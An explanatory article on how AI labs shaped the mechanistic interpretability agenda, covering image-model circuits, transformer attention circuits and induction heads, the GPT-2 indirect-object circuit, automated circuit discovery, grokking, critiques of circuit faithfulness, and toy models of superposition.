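# How AI labs set the interpretability research agenda, from transformer circuits to sparse autoencoders

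## What interpretability research is and who does it

Interpretability research studies what neural networks compute internally and how that computation produces their behaviour. A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a piece of text, into an output by doing simple arithmetic with a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters. Engineers choose an architecture and a training procedure, and training sets the weights by adjusting them repeatedly until the network does its task well. The engineers can then read every weight and every intermediate number the network computes for a given input, but they lack an explanation of what these numbers mean.

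Researchers have tried to make AI models understandable in several ways. Some build models that people can read from the start, such as decision trees. Others take an existing large network and try to explain a particular decision, often with a saliency map, which marks the pixels or words that most influenced it. Mechanistic interpretability studies the computations inside a network to learn how it solves a whole class of problems. This division comes from *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review with 29 authors from companies, universities and nonprofits. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition, which also requires researchers to change something inside the network and observe the effect. In everyday use, the term is looser than either definition. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe,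 2024) identifies four senses in circulation, one of which refers to the authors' social circle rather than their methods.

### Inside a transformer

Most interpretability research now studies transformers, the architecture behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer language model takes a text and assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) that could come next.

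A transformer begins by looking up a vector for each token in the text, which is a list of hundreds of numbers in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream at that token's position. The stream then passes through a stack of layers (96 in OpenAI's GPT-3), each of which reads it, computes something from it and adds the result back in. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector into one score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores become probabilities. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) points out that a model with no layers could still learn which token tends to follow which, for instance that "Obama" often comes after "Barack". The model needs layers to make predictions that depend on more than the current token.

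Each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between positions. It has several attention heads that run in parallel, and each head computes, for every token, how much to draw on the tokens up to that point and what to copy from them. In "the river burst its bank", a head could carry information from "river" to the position of "bank", and later layers could then treat the word as a piece of land rather than a business. The other part, the MLP (multi-layer perceptron, or feed-forward layer), processes each position separately. Each of its neurons takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream, passes it through a simple non-linear function, and adds the result back to the stream along a fixed direction. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

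Write h for the residual stream as it enters a layer. Leaving out a rescaling step known as layer normalisation, the layer does this:

h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

At any depth, the residual stream is the sum of the original token vector and whatever each attention head and MLP has added so far. This is a large part of why researchers find transformers tractable, since they can ask how much each term contributed.

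A network's activations are the numbers it computes as it processes an input. They change with each input, while the weights stay fixed once training ends. Researchers treat a layer's activations at one position in the input as a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. A direction in that space is a particular mixture of neurons, and the simplest direction is a single neuron.

### "Zoom In" and its three claims

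The research programme that Anthropic later applied to transformers began with image models. Chris Olah led a small team at OpenAI called Clarity, which spent years studying InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories. InceptionV1 has about 10,000 neurons, few enough, according to the online journal Distill, for a group to go through them one at a time. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, March 2020) explained the team's reasons for doing so and made three claims, which the team called speculative and deliberately stated strongly.

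"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" claims that features are the basic units of a neural network. It defines a feature as a direction in a layer's activation space, often just one neuron, that typically responds to something a person can name. Its best example is a family of neurons in an early layer that fire at curved edges with a radius of around 60 pixels, each preferring a different orientation. The paper gives seven arguments that these neurons detect curves. Images generated to make a neuron fire as hard as possible showed curves. When researchers rotated a photograph that excited one neuron, that neuron stopped firing and the next in the family started. They also set the weights of a small network by hand, following their own account of how the detectors work, and its neurons behaved much like the originals. A wrong theory would be least likely to pass this last test. Even so,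 the paper allows that the neurons might have some rare, unnoticed second trigger.

The second claim was that weights connect features into circuits, which can also be understood. For example, a five-by-five grid of weights connects an early curve detector to a later, more refined one, and the positive weights in the grid are arranged in a curve. The later neuron fires when the earlier ones have found short pieces of curve in the right places. A larger circuit, spanning four layers, detects left-facing and right-facing dog heads along separate pathways that inhibit each other, and then merges the two. Such claims are falsifiable, because anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights.

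The remaining claim, universality, was that similar features and circuits form in different networks. The evidence was thin, and the paper described it as anecdotal. The researchers had seen curve detectors and one other low-level feature in four well-known vision models, but had not shown that the same circuits produced them. The claim matters because, if it holds, what one team learns about its own model is useful to everyone else. Otherwise, each important model needs studying afresh, and the companies that own those models are the best placed to do it.

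Olah and colleagues acknowledged that their claims about features and universality were not new, and that some neurons did not fit their approach. One neuron was polysemantic, meaning it responded to several unrelated things: cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. Polysemantic neurons quickly make circuits hard to interpret, because a connection between two neurons with five meanings each could represent any of 25 relationships. In one case, the network seemed to build a clean car detector and then, a layer later, spread the car feature over neurons that mostly detected dogs. The team named this superposition, and much of the field's later work started from it, though Cammarata now argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that he and others misread the early evidence.

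### From OpenAI to Anthropic

"Zoom In" opened the Circuits thread, a series of short articles that ran until April 2021 in Distill, a journal Olah had helped found. In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, a forum post based on conversations with Olah, the safety researcher Evan Hubinger wrote that machine learning gave academic credit mainly for beating benchmarks, and that Distill was meant to let people build careers on understanding models instead. Olah hoped to win over researchers who lacked the computing power to train large models, and to recruit neuroscientists and systems biologists. The Circuits thread had an open Slack channel where newcomers could ask for a small project. Olah therefore wanted to change what outsiders worked on before interpretability had produced any of the results that later attracted them.

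Olah also coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish circuit analysis from saliency maps, which were then losing credibility. Members of the group left OpenAI for Anthropic, and in December 2021 the new team published its first long paper (Elhage et al.). The paper named the Distill series as its predecessor and described the goal as reverse engineering, comparable to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. The team published it on its own website, the Transformer Circuits Thread, where most of its major work has since appeared without going through a journal. The site also carries informal notes, which Anthropic asks people to read like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting.

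### The other groups

Google DeepMind has several interpretability teams. The most important here is the mechanistic interpretability team under Neel Nanda, who worked for Olah at Anthropic and is the second author of the 2021 paper. Nanda told the 80,000 Hours podcast that Olah's work on image models first made him think networks might be fully understandable, a hope he has since given up.

OpenAI kept doing interpretability research after the Circuits group left. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that the outside organisations Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would examine its models and safeguards from within the company. Cammarata now works at Goodfire, an interpretability startup.

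Universities have been doing interpretability research the longest. In 1986, Geoffrey Hinton was examining what hidden units represent. From about 2016, researchers in natural language processing studied language models with probes. To build a probe, they collect a model's activations on many sentences, label each sentence for some property, such as whether its subject is plural, and train a simple classifier to predict the label from the activations. If the classifier succeeds, the activations contain the information, but the model may not use it, as critics of probing pointed out early on. Some probes also seemed to extract more from random vectors than from trained ones. University researchers responded with better controls and with causal tests, in which they altered the activations and observed how the output changed. By 2018 they had a workshop, BlackboxNLP, and by 2020 a track at the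 main conference in their field.

This older tradition matters when judging who led whom. Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that circuit analysis was a departure in computer vision, where interpretability mostly meant saliency maps. But when the Circuits group turned to language in 2021, it entered a field whose researchers were already pursuing similar goals with similar methods, and it mostly did not engage with them.

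Independent researchers make up the rest of the field. Many came from outside machine learning because they worried that advanced AI might be catastrophic. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their findings on the forums LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, on Discord and Slack, or at invitation-only workshops, where academics seldom saw them. Training programmes became a common way to enter the field, especially MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), which began in 2021. The labs run programmes too. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report on a project from Anthropic's fellowship that improved one of the company's methods for reading out a model's intermediate concepts, partly by adopting a refinement from a LessWrong post.

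### Agendas and influence

"Zoom In" compared interpretability to Thomas Kuhn's description of a field without a paradigm, whose researchers do not agree on what to study, which methods to use, or how to judge the results. The comparison came from Tom McGrath, then at DeepMind. Such a field lacks a research agenda, which has four parts: an object of study, the units in which to describe it, a method, and a measure of success. In "Zoom In", the object was a trained vision network, the units were features and circuits, and the method was to visualise neurons and read the weights between them. Success meant a falsifiable statement that survived testing. Someone probing a language model for grammar also studies a trained network, but describes it in the categories of linguistics, trains classifiers on it, and measures success by accuracy above a suitable control.

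Anthropic's agenda for transformers was similar to the one for image models. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) describes the transformer agenda as an attempt to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components and explaining how these interact. Lindsey adds that the team has since shifted its priorities towards nearer-term safety work.

One group can shape another's agenda by supplying concepts, since people who think in terms of circuits look for circuits. It can also supply tools and models, because researchers who cannot afford to train a large model, or to build the software for analyzing one, will study whatever others release. Hiring and funding are another source of influence. Researchers in this field move easily between institutions. McGrath had gone to Goodfire by January 2025, and by that December Bilal Chughtai, a lead author of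 the *Open Problems* review from Apollo Research, had co-written a DeepMind team statement, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, with Nanda and Lewis Smith, among others. Anthropic backs Goodfire, and OpenAI considered buying it, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* (2026). Much of the funding for outsiders, though, has come from other sources, including charities linked to effective altruism, which have given millions in grants for mechanistic interpretability.

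The claim that one group set another's agenda is a causal one, and the order of publication is not enough to establish it. Two groups may respond to the same outside event. GPT-3 drew researchers of every kind to language models, including the Circuits group, so a shared interest in transformers after 2020 is not evidence that anyone was following Anthropic. Citations can also mislead, because they may record where people learned of an idea rather than where it began. Nanda's guide to the field credited activation patching, a technique in which researchers copy activations from one run of a model into another, to a 2022 paper, although university groups had applied it to neural networks in 2020.

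Better evidence of a lab's influence comes from choices that the problem did not force. If outsiders adopt a lab's vocabulary, specific architecture and scoring method when they had other options, coincidence is a poor explanation. A burst of work straight after a lab's result is also evidence, especially if it comes from people new to the topic, and so is testimony like Nanda's. It would be even more telling if outsiders dropped a method when the lab did, without new evidence of their own. Earlier dates, separate citations and different terminology all suggest independent discovery.

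University researchers had been publishing on sparse coding, which represents data with a few active elements out of many, since at least 2018. In 2023 Anthropic reported promising results from sparse autoencoders, a method of this kind, and Saphra and Wiegreffe list eleven follow-ups from the next year alone. Anthropic did not invent the underlying idea, which is decades old, but its result seems to have led so many people to work on it at once. Showing that a lab influenced a line of research therefore takes different evidence from showing that it had the idea first.

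## Circuits: describing a transformer as readable parts

In December 2021 Elhage and colleagues applied the idea of circuits to language models, starting with very small transformers. Their models had at most two layers, with attention but no MLPs, biases or layer normalisation. These simplifications let them rewrite a whole model as a sum of terms and inspect each term separately. The rewriting only regroups the arithmetic, so the model's output stays the same. They acknowledged that little of the mathematics was new. Dong and colleagues had already derived the same sum to study what attention networks can express, but using it to interpret trained models was new.

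### What an attention head computes

Transformers are usually described as stacking the results of all the attention heads in a layer and multiplying the stack by one large matrix. Cutting this matrix into blocks, one per head, turns the calculation into a sum of independent additions to the residual stream, so researchers can study each head separately from the others in its layer.

A head has four weight matrices: Q (query), K (key), V (value) and O (output). Write hᵢ for the residual stream at position i in the text. The head computes a score for each pair of positions:

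sᵢⱼ = (Q hᵢ) · (K hⱼ) = hᵢᵀ QᵀK hⱼ

Position i receives information, and j is an earlier position (or i itself) that could supply it. The score is high when the vectors Q hᵢ and K hⱼ point the same way. A function known as softmax turns the scores for position i into attention weights Aᵢⱼ, which are positive and add up to one. The head then adds the following to the stream at position i, where Σⱼ stands for a sum over the positions j:

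outputᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ OV hⱼ

In an attention head, the matrices Q and K appear only in the product QᵀK, and V and O only in the product OV. The QK circuit, which runs through QᵀK, determines which tokens the head attends to, and the OV circuit determines what information it copies from them. In "the river burst its bank", a head's QK circuit might link "bank" to "river", and its OV circuit would determine which information about "river" reaches "bank". Researchers can study the two circuits separately because, once the attention weights are fixed, the head's output is a linear function of the residual stream.

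### Multiplying out the paths

Take a model with one layer of attention. Let E be the matrix that turns a token into its starting vector, and U the matrix that turns the final stream into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Let tⱼ be a list with a one in the slot for the token at position j and zeros elsewhere. The stream then enters the layer as E tⱼ, and multiplying everything out gives:

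logitsᵢ = UE tᵢ + Σₙ Σⱼ Aⁿᵢⱼ UOⁿVⁿE tⱼ

Here n numbers the heads. The term UE tᵢ is the direct path from the current token to the prediction, the only path in a model with no layers. Every other term is a path through a single head. The product UOⁿVⁿE is a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. Each entry gives how much attending to one token changes the logit of another. A second table, EᵀQᵀKE, gives how strongly each token attends to each other token.

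With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, such a table has about 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues looked through the largest entries and found three-token patterns, which they named skip-trigrams. In one, an earlier "keep" followed by the current token "in" makes "mind" more likely next. By their measure, ten of the twelve heads in a one-layer model mostly copied earlier tokens. The tables also showed why a head that promotes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also promote the mistaken "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Its OV circuit depends only on the token it attends to, not on whether the current token is "in" or "at".

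It is debatable how far this counts as understanding the model. Elhage and colleagues compared it to understanding a giant linear regression or a large database. The algorithm is no longer a mystery, but nobody can hold all the entries in mind.

### Induction heads

In a two-layer transformer, attention heads in the second layer can use the output of heads in the first. The most important discovery was the induction head, which continues a sequence that has occurred earlier in the text.

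For example, the tokeniser splits "Dursley", a name from the opening of *Harry Potter*, into "D", "urs" and "ley". Suppose the name has occurred once and the model has just reached "D" again. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from every position to the one before it and copies information about that token forward. The stream at the first "urs" therefore records that the previous token was "D". In the second layer, the induction head at the new "D" forms a query from the current token and compares it with these records. The first "urs" matches best, so the head attends there and its OV circuit raises the logit of "urs". One token later, the same process produces "ley".

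In the notation above, with subscripts 1 and 2 for the layers of the two heads, the induction head's score contains the term

(Q₂ hᵢ) · (K₂ O₁V₁ hⱼ₋₁)

This term is large when the token at position j−1, just before the candidate, matches the current token at i. Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition because the first head's output feeds into the second head's keys. A standard one-layer model has no earlier head to supply the records, so it never develops induction heads.

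The rule doesn't depend on particular words, so it should also work on nonsense. The team tested this with a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, and the heads attended where the theory predicted. They also checked the weights, using a measure based on eigenvalues, and found that the induction heads' QK circuits matched identical tokens and their OV circuits copied them. A software bug caused an error in one of the paper's diagrams. The corrected version still shows the link to the previous-token head, but two of the induction heads also use a head that attends to the last several tokens, so even in this tiny model the circuit is somewhat messier than the simple account.

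### From small models to large ones

The larger question was whether induction heads matter in models that people use. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) argued that these heads might account for most in-context learning, a model's ability to predict text better as it sees more of it. The Anthropic team measured this ability by comparing prediction error at the 500th token and the 50th. They studied 34 transformers, the largest with 13 billion parameters, at many points during training.

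In every model with more than one layer, in-context learning appeared abruptly, roughly between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. The gap between the two errors grew from less than 0.15 nats (a unit of prediction error based on natural logarithms) to about 0.4 and stayed there. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the change caused a visible bump in the training curve.

Two events that occur together may share a cause, so the team also experimented on the models directly. They altered the architecture so that each key could mix in the key of the previous token, which makes an induction head possible in a single layer. One-layer models then went through the change, and two-layer models did so earlier than before. In the most direct test, the team removed heads from trained models. In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context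 learning.

Olsson and colleagues did not have such removals for the largest models. They also had only about 15 training snapshots of these models, and the MLPs made the circuits too hard to read from the weights. They rated their evidence as strong and causal for small attention-only models, but only medium and correlational for the claim about large ones. They did find heads in the 13-billion-parameter model that copied random sequences and also did more abstract work. When the model processed a German sentence, one of these heads attended to the matching words in earlier English and French versions. This makes the broad claim plausible, though the abrupt change might also be the moment when models learn to combine heads in general, which would produce induction heads among other things.

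Later work has supplied some of the missing evidence. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports removing all induction heads from three language models and testing them on synthetic token sequences. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, and the one with 3 billion did much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads made little difference. This is causal evidence, but only for one artificial task. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues at ETH Zürich studied the theory in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025). They proved that, for a simplified transformer, training stays within 19 dimensions of the space of possible weights, and found that three of these account for the emergence of an induction head. The time the head takes to emerge grows with the square of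 the context length.

### The indirect-object circuit

Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, was the first outside group to describe a large circuit in a real language model. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) examined how GPT-2 small finishes a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John then gives a drink to someone. The correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object. GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, scored the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 examples.

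The researchers worked backwards from the output, using a method they call path patching. They ran the model on a normal sentence, replaced what one head sent along a chosen path with its output on a sentence containing three unrelated names, and measured how much the preference for "Mary" shrank. This led them to 26 heads in seven classes, which together carry out a short algorithm. Some heads detect that "John" has occurred twice. S-inhibition heads use this signal to steer attention away from "John", and name-mover heads then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. Induction heads were also part of the circuit, where they unexpectedly helped to signal that a name was a duplicate.

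Wang and colleagues set out three tests for a circuit:

- **Faithfulness:** the circuit alone should perform as well as the whole model. With every other head fixed at its average output on the three-name sentences, the circuit kept 87% of the model's preference for the right name.
- **Completeness:** the circuit and the model should go on behaving alike when both lose the same heads. Randomly chosen sets of heads revealed no problem, but a targeted search found sets for which the gap was as large as 87% of the original preference.
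- **Minimality:** every head should contribute something. All of them did, though some contributed only about 1%.

The circuit failed on completeness partly because other heads can take over from the name-mover heads. When the researchers disabled all the name-mover heads, the preference fell by only 5%. A cruder circuit without these backup heads was also about as faithful as the full one, so a high faithfulness score is weak evidence that researchers have found everything the model uses.

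Redwood's project took its notation, its division into QK and OV circuits and the idea of induction heads from Anthropic. Its path patching extends a causal method that Vig and colleagues had applied to language models in 2020. Wang and colleagues' circuit connected whole attention heads, not the features that circuits connected in "Zoom In". Describing circuits in terms of heads was easier, and much of the later work outside Anthropic did the same.

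### Automating the search

Finding the indirect-object circuit took a lot of expert labour. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) noticed that researchers kept following the same three steps: choosing a behaviour and a way to score it, dividing the model into units, and repeatedly patching activations to remove whatever did not matter. Their algorithm, ACDC, automates the last step.

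ACDC starts at the output and moves back through the model, one connection at a time. It replaces the signal on a connection with the signal from a corrupted prompt, which lacks the behaviour under study. Call the full model G and what is left of it H. The algorithm deletes a connection e for good if

D(G‖H without e) − D(G‖H) < τ

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far H's predictions are from G's, and τ is a threshold the researcher sets. A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit.

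In one test, GPT-2 small had to complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, all of which earlier researchers had identified by hand, and recovered all five types of component in the known circuit. It was less reliable in other tests. Its results changed with the corrupted prompts and the scoring rule, and it tended to miss heads that work against the right answer. Conmy and colleagues also warned that the hand-identified circuits they compared its results against probably contained mistakes.

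*MechRL* (2026) automates the search further by training an agent with reinforcement learning to delete connections. A single agent found faithful circuits for twelve behaviours, and could then be applied to new behaviours without a new search. This reduces the work of finding a circuit, but someone still has to work out what its parts do.

### Modular addition and grokking

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, came closer to a full explanation by studying a much smaller problem. In grokking, a network first memorises its training examples and fails on new ones, then long afterwards suddenly gets the new ones right. Nanda had left Anthropic and was working independently, but the team writes that the work draws heavily on Anthropic's framework, and Nanda credits Olah's mentorship with making the investigation possible.

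The researchers trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, which is like adding hours on a 113-hour clock. They trained it on 30% of all possible pairs. It soon fitted these perfectly, but generalised to the rest only after around 10,000 passes through the data.

Nanda and colleagues found that the network had learned to add by rotation. It represents each input a as a point on a circle, with coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k. It then combines the two inputs by a school identity:

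cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

For each candidate answer c, the last matrices compute cos(w(a+b−c)), which is largest when c is the right answer. With only one such wave, some wrong answers would score almost as high. The network used five waves, each with a different w. They all peak at the right answer and largely cancel elsewhere.

A formula built from these five frequencies explained 95% of the variance in the network's logits. Removing any one of the five from the output seriously hurt performance, whereas removing everything else reduced the network's error on new pairs by 70%. That improvement would be hard to explain if the account were wrong.

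Because the researchers knew the algorithm, they could track how it developed by measuring how well the network did with only the five frequencies and how well it did without them. The network memorised for the first 1,400 passes. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400 it gradually built the rotation algorithm, although its results on new pairs barely changed. Those results improved suddenly afterwards, while weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, removed the memorised solution.

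Barez and colleagues still describe grokking as the setting where such measures have been demonstrated most completely. They also report a later theory that memorising and generalising circuits compete, which correctly predicted that a network could slip back into memorising. Even on this simple task, however, two networks can behave alike and need separate explanations. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) reports that Zhong and colleagues found some networks that add by a method nicknamed "Pizza", which differs from the "Clock" method.

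### How much a narrow circuit explains

All of these studies examined behaviours likely to have a neat explanation. Wang and colleagues said they picked the indirect-object task partly because an interpretable algorithm can solve it. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reused the same task and model because success is easy to score and the results can be compared with earlier work. Nanda and colleagues conceded that their analysis took much manual effort and that their measures apply to only one task. In 2023, Olah noted that the indirect-object circuit had been studied only on a narrow range of text.

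Wang and colleagues' defence was an analogy with model organisms in biology, where close study of one species leads to discoveries about many. The analogy holds for induction heads, which researchers have found in many models, but it is less secure for whole circuits. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) compares models with about a billion parameters and finds that circuits may not carry over between architectures. If the same is true at the scale of commercial models, outsiders would learn little about Claude or GPT-4 from a circuit found in an open model, and each model would need its own analysis.

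A further problem is that small changes in how researchers measure faithfulness often lead to very different scores for the same circuit, according to Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*. They identified six choices that researchers make when measuring faithfulness, including whether to disable whole components or single connections, and what to put in place of the missing activations. They compared seven earlier studies, and no two had made the same choices.

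The reason is that the replacement value partly defines the task. Wang and colleagues replaced the heads outside their circuit with averages over sentences that had the same grammar but different names. These averages preserve the grammar, so the circuit only has to predict which name comes next. With zeros, the circuit would have had to supply the grammar too. Miller and colleagues ask researchers to state exactly which claim a score supports, without concluding that any one method is correct. By that standard, the 87% is a sound answer to a narrower question than how GPT-2 identifies indirect objects.

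Rewording the prompts can also change the circuit. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small used largely different circuits for different sentence templates on a single grammar task. Since the number of possible templates is effectively unlimited, it may be impossible to find a complete circuit for a task. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) collects opposing evidence. In one experiment from 2024, the indirect-object circuit kept working on prompts where its supposed algorithm should have failed, using all the same heads and some extra connections. This suggests that the heads are a real unit of the model, not an artifact of the prompts, and that the three-step description of what they do was incomplete.

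Li and Subramani's *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) raises the most serious doubt. They used two search methods to extract circuits for six tasks in five newer models, then tested whether each circuit was specific to its task. Circuits made of attention heads and MLP layers were stable. Components that appeared in the circuits for at least half of a task's examples typically made up 88.6% of the circuit for any one example. But with one of the methods, disabling a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than disabling another task's circuit. Circuits made of individual neurons were specific to their tasks but shared few neurons from one example to the next. The search method affected which components were in a circuit more than the task did. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an overlap of 0.23 (1 means identical), while one method's circuits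 for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

Better units might help. Anthropic's later attribution graphs connect features instead of heads, but Li and Subramani have preliminary evidence that circuits of features are not both stable and specific either. Much of the overlap between tasks came from MLP layers, which made up about 4% of the components in Meta's Llama-3.2-3B but as much as 41% of a circuit. MLPs hold two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, but Elhage and colleagues had left them out of their framework because the team could seldom tell what the neurons represented.

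## Superposition: why single neurons were thought unreadable

MLP neurons were hard to interpret because many were polysemantic, meaning they responded to several unrelated things. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a neuron in a small language model that fired on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The InceptionV1 neuron that responded to both cat faces and car fronts was also polysemantic, but the problem seemed worse in language models. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, cites similar findings from outside Anthropic, including a 2020 study in which Geva and colleagues found an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns per neuron in a small language model.

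Such neurons make circuits hard to read. In attention-only models, Anthropic's team had avoided the problem by multiplying out the matrices. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains that the non-linear function in an MLP rules that out.

### Polysemanticity and its possible causes

Superposition is a hypothesis about the cause of the polysemanticity that researchers observe. Under this hypothesis, the network represents more features than the layer has neurons, so the features have to share neurons.

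There are other possible causes. A network might have no more features than neurons, but represent them along directions that don't line up with the neurons. Each neuron would then respond to a mixture of features, and researchers could undo the mixing by rotating the axes. Or a neuron might respond to a single concept that people have not recognised. Elhage and colleagues could not rule this out, but thought it unlikely that a cat's paw and the front of a car have something deep in common. The remedy depends on the cause. If the cause is superposition, no rotation can give each feature its own axis, because there are more features than axes.

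A space with n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. In superposition, a network uses these extra directions to represent many more than n features. The features then interfere with one another, so when one is active, others appear to be slightly active too. Interference does little harm if features are sparse, meaning rarely active, because two overlapping features will seldom occur together.

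The idea of superposition predates Anthropic's work on it. Arora and colleagues had suggested that the vector for a word with several meanings stores those meanings in superposition, and mathematicians working on compressed sensing had long studied how to recover a long, sparse list of numbers from a shorter one. In 2020, "Zoom In" used the idea to explain polysemantic neurons. Two years later, "Softmax Linear Units" acknowledged that interpretability researchers often treated superposition as the default explanation because it was intuitively appealing, even though there was little evidence for it.

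### The toy model

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) supplied a direct demonstration in networks small enough to understand completely. They trained a network to squeeze a list of n numbers into m dimensions, with m smaller than n, and then rebuild the list. Each number stands for one feature. It is zero most of the time and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network computes

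h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here x is the original list, h is the compressed version and x′ is the attempt to rebuild x. The function ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each feature has its own column Wᵢ in the matrix W, which is its direction in the smaller space, and Wᵀ uses the same directions to read the features back out. The bias b is a constant for each feature. Training minimises the error

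L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − xᵢ′)²

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i, or how much a mistake about it costs. In a language model, an important feature would be one that improves many predictions.

Without the ReLU, such a network does best by keeping the m most important features and discarding the rest, however sparse they are. With the ReLU, it can store more than m features if they are sparse enough. Elhage and colleagues give an example with five features and two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

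### Two features in one dimension

A smaller case shows why sharing can pay. Take two features that are either on (1) or off (0), each on with probability p, independently of the other. The network has one dimension for both and no bias. If it gives them the weights +1 and −1, then h = x₁ − x₂, and the rebuilt values are

x₁′ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

x₂′ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

| x₁, x₂ | h | x₁′, x₂′ | Squared error |
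|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | −1 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 2 |

The network recovers each feature exactly when it is on alone, and loses both when they are on together. That happens with probability p², so the expected squared error is 2p². If the dimension instead goes to the first feature alone, with weights 1 and 0, the network misses the second feature whenever it is on, for an expected error of p. Sharing the dimension is better whenever p is below one half. At p = 0.01, it reduces the error by a factor of 50.

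The ReLU makes this possible. When only the first feature is on, the second output would be −1, and the ReLU changes it to the correct value, 0. Without the ReLU, sharing would give a loss of 2p, which is always worse than p. Adding a bias would let the network output the average value of a feature it has dropped. The pattern would stay the same, but with these weights and the best bias for each option, the break-even point would fall from 0.5 to about 0.38.

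A less important feature is worth storing only if it and its partner are rare enough. Suppose a mistake about the second feature counts only I times as much as one about the first, with I below 1. Sharing then gives an average loss of (1 + I)p², and dropping the second feature gives Ip, so sharing is better only when p is below I/(1 + I). With I = 0.1, each feature has to be on less than one time in eleven.

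### Phase changes and polygons

Elhage and colleagues trained networks to represent two features in one dimension, using many combinations of sparsity and importance. The networks either ignored the second feature, stored it opposite the first, or gave it the dimension to itself, and the best choice switched abruptly as sparsity and importance varied. They called this a phase change, as when water freezes. Tom McGrath, then at DeepMind, solved the case without a bias exactly and found that some of the transitions were smooth. He also found another solution, in which the network gives both features nearly the same weight and confuses them, which occurs when both are important and not very sparse.

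With more features, the arrangements become geometric. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, and measured what fraction of a dimension each feature had:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

The numerator is close to 1 if the network represents the feature. The denominator, in which Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ scaled to length one, adds up how far all the features, including feature i itself, extend along feature i's direction. A feature with a dimension to itself scores 1, and each feature in a pair pointing in opposite directions scores 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. The scores clustered at a few fractions, although they could have taken any value. Features at 2/3 formed triangles, those at 3/4 formed tetrahedra, and those at 2/5 formed pentagons. Similar shapes solve the Thomson problem of how electrons that repel one another will settle on a sphere. Interference acts like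 this repulsion by pushing features' directions apart.

Correlations between features changed the arrangement. Features that always occurred together ended up at right angles where there was room, and features that never did were opposite each other. Elhage and colleagues found the geometry almost too elegant to be true and suspected it was at least partly a quirk of their setup.

An MLP has to compute as well as store features, so the team tested whether a network could do both in superposition. They trained one with 40 neurons to compute the absolute values of 100 features. An exact solution needs two neurons per feature, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). When features were common, each neuron handled one feature and the network left out the less important ones. When each feature was active one time in a thousand, every neuron was highly polysemantic. At frequencies in between, the network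 had single-feature neurons for the most important features and polysemantic neurons for the others, much as in real networks.

These results are reliable for the toy networks themselves. Researchers at Redwood, DeepMind and OpenAI, and several independent researchers, reproduced parts of them, as Elhage and colleagues record in comments published with the paper. In their replication, Redwood researchers found that the phase diagram looked quite different with other activation functions, so the conditions under which superposition occurs depend on details of the network's design.

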